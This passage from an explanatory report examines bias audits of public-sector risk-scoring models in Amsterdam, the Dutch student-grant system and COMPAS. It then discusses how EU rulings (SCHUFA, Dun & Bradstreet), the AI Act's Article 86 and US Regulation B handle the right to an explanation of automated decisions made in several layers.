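The share of cases worth investigating is also far above 7% in both groups. The figures are useful for comparing the groups, but not for predicting how many ordinary applicants the model would flag.

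### Reweighting and the pilot

The city first tried Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the applications it flagged, and the trial had no consequences for the applicants. By the city's chosen measure, people without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

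The city also ran the test on its caseworkers, which governments rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the city *reweighted* its training data. Investigation-worthy cases counted for less if the person had a non-Western nationality and for more if they had a Western one. For cases not worth investigating, it did the reverse. Suppose each group has 100 files, of which 60 are investigation-worthy in the non-Western group and 40 in the Western group. In the standard version of the technique, each of the 60 counts as 0.83 of a case and each of the 40 as 1.25, so the investigation-worthy cases in each group add up to 50. The weighted data then has no overall link between nationality and the label for the model to learn through other features.

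This worked on the old applications, where Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share. But the difference in false discovery rates grew considerably, and so did the difference between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that balancing the errors for migrants as a whole could leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain areas.

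In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city then piloted it on live applications. The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to the city's register. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications.

This time the bias was in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch nationals more likely than other applicants. The model also led to more investigations than the old process, and the applications it flagged were hardly more likely to warrant one.

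Like the intensive-care trees trained on balanced data, the model probably overstated the risk, and this is a plausible cause of the increase in investigations. If 7% of applicants were worth investigating, and they resembled the positive training cases, an applicant with a score of 0.56 would have about a 9% chance of being worth investigating. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations.

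The reversed bias is harder to explain, and Lighthouse Reports does not settle on a cause. Chance may have played a part. If the model had wrongly flagged 146 of 800 women and 120 of 800 men, it would have wrongly flagged 22% more women than men, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The applicants may also have changed since 2021. The curves did not change when the pilot began, so rereading them could not have revealed the problem.

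In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

### Three readable criteria that went unchallenged for a decade

A simpler Dutch system is stronger evidence that bias can go unnoticed in readable rules. From 2012 to 2023, the agency that pays student grants scored students on the risk that they were secretly living with their parents, since students living away from home get more money. The score used only type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Four types of education, five age groups and eight known distances make 160 combinations, which would fit on a few printed pages. Vocational students, younger students and those living close to their parents got higher scores.

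*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the unequal treatment went unnoticed for more than ten years and affected over 350,000 students. The agency held no data on students' origins, but the national statistics office eventually supplied it for groups of students. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used this data to follow students through the process in 2014. The score labeled students with a non-European migration background as high-risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin.

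After students received a risk score, officials chose by hand whom to visit. They chose students with a non-European background 6.2 times as often as students of Dutch origin. Among students already scored as high-risk, the ratio was 5.5. An audit of the scoring rules alone would have missed this larger part of the problem. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice in individual officials and suggests that their instructions, such as to skip student residences, may have contributed to the disparity.

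Holstege and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could get a warning of possible bias without any data on students' origin. Their program sorts students into clusters with very different rates of high-risk labels. In the cluster with the highest rate, 50% of students were labelled high-risk and an estimated 41% had a non-European background. In the cluster with the lowest rate, the figures were 3% and 10%. The program found the group labelled high-risk most often, but estimating how many of its students had a non-European background required the statistics office's data.

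The Dutch government apologized and set aside €61 million in compensation. Nobody can tell from the data whether students with a migration background misused the grant more often, because the agency checked too few students at random.

### Access and what it allowed

In each of these cases, outsiders' access determined which questions they could answer. Access to COMPAS, the American risk score, was the reverse of that in Rotterdam. Journalists had the scores and the later criminal records, so they could compare errors by race, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out that defendants and independent experts still cannot fully examine how the score is calculated.

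| System | What outsiders had | What they could check | What stayed unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | Code, model, training records without results | How each input changes a score | Whether high-scoring groups broke the rules more often |
| Amsterdam | Code, models, counts of right and wrong flags by group | Errors by group, before and after reweighting and in the pilot | Errors for combined groups, such as migrant women |
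| Student grants | Rules, scores, counts by origin | Whom the agency labeled and visited | Whether misuse differed between groups |
| COMPAS | Scores, later criminal records | Errors by race | How the score is calculated |

Amsterdam's form of access could suit other cities that cannot share records of individual applicants, as privacy law prevented Amsterdam from doing. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the reporters wrote the tests, city staff ran them on the real records, and the reporters received only totals. The totals covered eight groupings, such as gender and Dutch citizenship, in three datasets and for the model before and after reweighting.

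The arrangement required the reporters to trust the city, which could have sent wrong or invented numbers. They saw no sign of this, and the totals largely matched internal reports that the city had not written for publication. But the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the conclusions were the same.

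Comparing the two cities also can't establish whether readable models are more or less biased than ensembles, because Rotterdam ranked people already on welfare while Amsterdam screened new applications, with different features and different definitions of a violation. Readability did let officials, critics and reporters in Amsterdam see which features the model used and argue about them, without spending months working out the direction of each effect. But the city reweighted the model and then abandoned it because of the counts of wrongly flagged applicants.

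Some of the people who built Smart Check wanted to continue the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about a year more to test and improve it. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping was also a decision, because it returned applicants to caseworkers whom the city had itself tested and found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Amsterdam promised a report on bias in the human process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

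## What courts and statutes require when decisions pass through several layers

Journalists needed two years to obtain Rotterdam's welfare model, but people whom an automated system turns down in the European Union have their own legal right to learn how the decision was made. When one organization calculates a score and another acts on it, a court must first decide which one owes them that information.

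### When the score itself counts as the decision

SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, gives lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. One lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method. It would not reveal the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy, and added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

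That last argument matters because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest on automated processing alone and significantly affect a person. People have stronger rights to information about such decisions. If SCHUFA had made no decision, it did not have to give OQ this additional information.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected the argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. It found that a credit score can meet all three conditions of Article 22:

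- There must be a *decision*. The GDPR has no definition of the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation.
- The decision must come from automated processing alone, as SCHUFA's scores did.
- It must have legal effects on the person or affect them to a similar degree. The German court had found that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.

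A score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency could decline to explain the score on the grounds that it had made no decision. The bank could not explain the score either, because banks generally don't know how the agency calculated it.

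The ruling also prohibits agencies from producing such scores unless the scores are necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or a law with suitable safeguards authorizes them. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether Germany's law on scoring meets that last condition. The German court had serious doubts, partly because the law regulates how companies use scores but not how agencies create them.

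Whether a score counts as a decision depends on what lenders do with it. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how banks behave. The CJEU set no percentage threshold for reliance on the score, so the same score could count as a decision at one bank but only as advice at another.

Suppose Nora's bank stops checking for missed payments and buys a payment score from an agency instead. The three rules and their weights stay the same, except that "low score" replaces "missed payment". Of 100 applicants with a low score, 95 have a mortgage, and 38 of those 95 also have a steady job and a guarantor. The bank's decision list, which starts with the refusal rule, turns down all 95. Its weighted vote turns down only 57, because for the other 38 a job and a guarantor together outvote a low score and a mortgage.

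The list closely resembles the SCHUFA case. If the bank uses the vote, the agency could argue that the bank does not draw strongly on the agency's score, although a court might well disagree given the 57% figure. The agency may not even know which procedure the bank uses.

### The procedure actually applied

In the second case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also showed that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment.

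In 2019 an Austrian court found this explanation inadequate. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK sued again, and the next court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to tell her. The expert said it had to disclose at least CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let CK check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

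In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), by contrast, the CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision about them works and of its result. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, and the explanation must be concise and easy to understand. The right exists mainly so that people can understand the reasons for a decision well enough to contest it.

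Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, because neither is concise or intelligible. The person must be able to tell which of their data the company used, and the company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The agency also had to explain why its real assessment of CK differed from the favorable one it had shown her.

The Court suggested that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far a change in a person's data would have led to a different result. This is essentially a contrastive explanation. The Court did not require it, and it did not ask for the smallest possible change, which is hard to find for large ensembles.

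A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or expose other people's data must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law excluded access as a rule whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that such a blanket exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR.

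This procedure also helps with the Austrian court's worry that a company could give a false explanation. An authority that receives the protected details can compare the agency's account with its real method, which CK could not have done.

### One refusal, two explanations

When two companies each hold one layer, neither may be able to give Nora a complete contrastive explanation. Suppose the agency starts everyone at 60 points and subtracts 25 for a missed payment and 10 for moving house twice in a year. Nora has done both, so her score is 25. The bank treats any score below 40 as low and refuses her under the first rule on its list because she has a mortgage and a low score.

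The agency can tell Nora that her score would have been 50 without the missed payment and 35 without the moves, but it doesn't know the bank's cutoff or that her mortgage matters. The bank can tell her that 40 points would have been enough to get the loan, because she has a steady job and a mortgage, but it doesn't know what lowered her score. Nora needs both answers to work out that she would have got the loan if she hadn't missed the payment, but that not moving wouldn't have been enough.

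Under the SCHUFA ruling, Nora can ask the agency for its part of the explanation, and the bank for the other part if the bank's refusal is itself fully automated. The CJEU has not said in either case who must combine the two parts. A bank could avoid the problem by requiring the agency to send each factor's effect along with the score.

A loan applicant's position is weaker if a loan officer reads the score and makes a real decision, because the bank's refusal is then not based on automated processing alone. If the officer often departs from the score, the score itself may not count as a decision either. Selection by a welfare-fraud model raises a similar question, since officials decide what happens after the score.

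### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some of these mixed decisions. *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions that an organization takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, including decisions where a person has the final say. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask the organization for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

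It is useful to ask what role the AI played in a layered system. The bank would have to tell Nora whether the score settled her case or was one of several considerations. But the right to this explanation exists only where EU law does not already provide it, so the GDPR takes precedence for fully automated decisions.

BEUC, a federation of European consumer organizations, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the standard from the Dun & Bradstreet case should also apply to Article 86 of the AI Act. The GDPR and the AI Act both use the word "meaningful", and in BEUC's view both rights exist so that people can use the information to defend themselves. The argument is plausible, but the phrase "main elements" in Article 86 could also be read as requiring a less detailed explanation than "the procedure and principles actually applied". BEUC asks for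 official guidelines and wants companies to explain such decisions without being asked.

It is uncertain whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. The AI Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026, but a week earlier the EU postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. Those duties now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which according to the National Law Review include credit assessment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

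The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. However, it concerns only high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the rules for classifying systems as high-risk among the postponed parts. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, and that nobody has a right to an explanation under this article before then.

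The bank has a second argument, which could still work after that date. Under the amended transition rule, a high-risk system already in use before the duties start falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The rule applies to each type and model rather than to each installation, so a bank might install a system in 2028 without new obligations if the vendor had first sold the same design in 2026. Systems intended for public authorities, such as welfare offices, must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case, but a bank that leaves its old scoring system unchanged may have no deadline.

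For now, Nora's safer course is to rely on the GDPR.

### Specific reasons in US credit law

Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must give specific reasons and indicate the principal ones, whether or not a machine made the decision. Citing the lender's internal standards or saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

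A lender that relies on a score therefore has to find out what produced it. Telling Nora "Your score was 25" would not be enough, even though the score is the only thing about her payment history that the bank's own rule tests. In practice, lenders usually list up to four reasons, each with a numeric code and a short text, such as balances that are too high compared with credit limits. The codes identify the main factors behind a credit score, so they carry part of the explanation from the first layer to the second. The CJEU found that banks generally lack this information.

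These duties are in the regulation itself, so they don't depend on the guidance that an agency may publish or withdraw about algorithms.

A list of principal reasons explains less than a contrastive explanation does, however. Nora's letter could name both the missed payment and the frequent moves, since both lowered her score. She could not tell from it that only the missed payment made the difference, or that her mortgage was part of the reason for the refusal. The American approach gives some reasons to more people than the European one, which can give a fuller account.

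### Readable models and explanations after the fact

These laws require reasons that a person can use, but none prescribes a type of model. That requirement differs from the technical definitions in earlier sections. A sufficient reason with twenty conditions guarantees the decision but may be too long to meet the CJEU's demand for a concise explanation. An American regulator may accept a short list of main factors even if they don't guarantee the decision.

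There is a good case that the law nevertheless favors readable models. The CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure *actually applied*, and a company with a short rule list can copy the relevant rule into its letter. Complexity does not excuse a company from explaining a decision, so a company that chooses a model it cannot explain bears the risk. The GDPR also requires companies to demonstrate compliance, which is easier if an authority can read the model and compare it with the letter.

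French law requires more of public bodies. Since 2016 they have had to tell people on request how much an algorithm contributed to a decision, which data it used, and which parameters and, where appropriate, weights it applied to their case. A scorecard can meet this requirement on one page. For a model like Rotterdam's, the equivalent would be 500 values, one from each tree.

The opposing view is that an explanation worked out after the decision can meet the same standard. The CJEU said that companies need not disclose the full algorithm, and logic solvers can compute the kind of explanation it suggested, even for boosted trees that nobody can read. A readable model also doesn't comply automatically. A printed list of a thousand rules would describe every step in detail, which the Court expressly found insufficient, and someone would still have to extract the reason that matters to the applicant.

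The wording of the judgments supports the second view's claim that a black box can be lawful. That claim is easier to defend when explanations are computed from the deployed model than when they come from a surrogate, which may describe a procedure the company never applied. Even with the deployed model, a bank may have no reliable way to summarize the principles behind a decision, although it can easily check whether a stated change would have reversed it.
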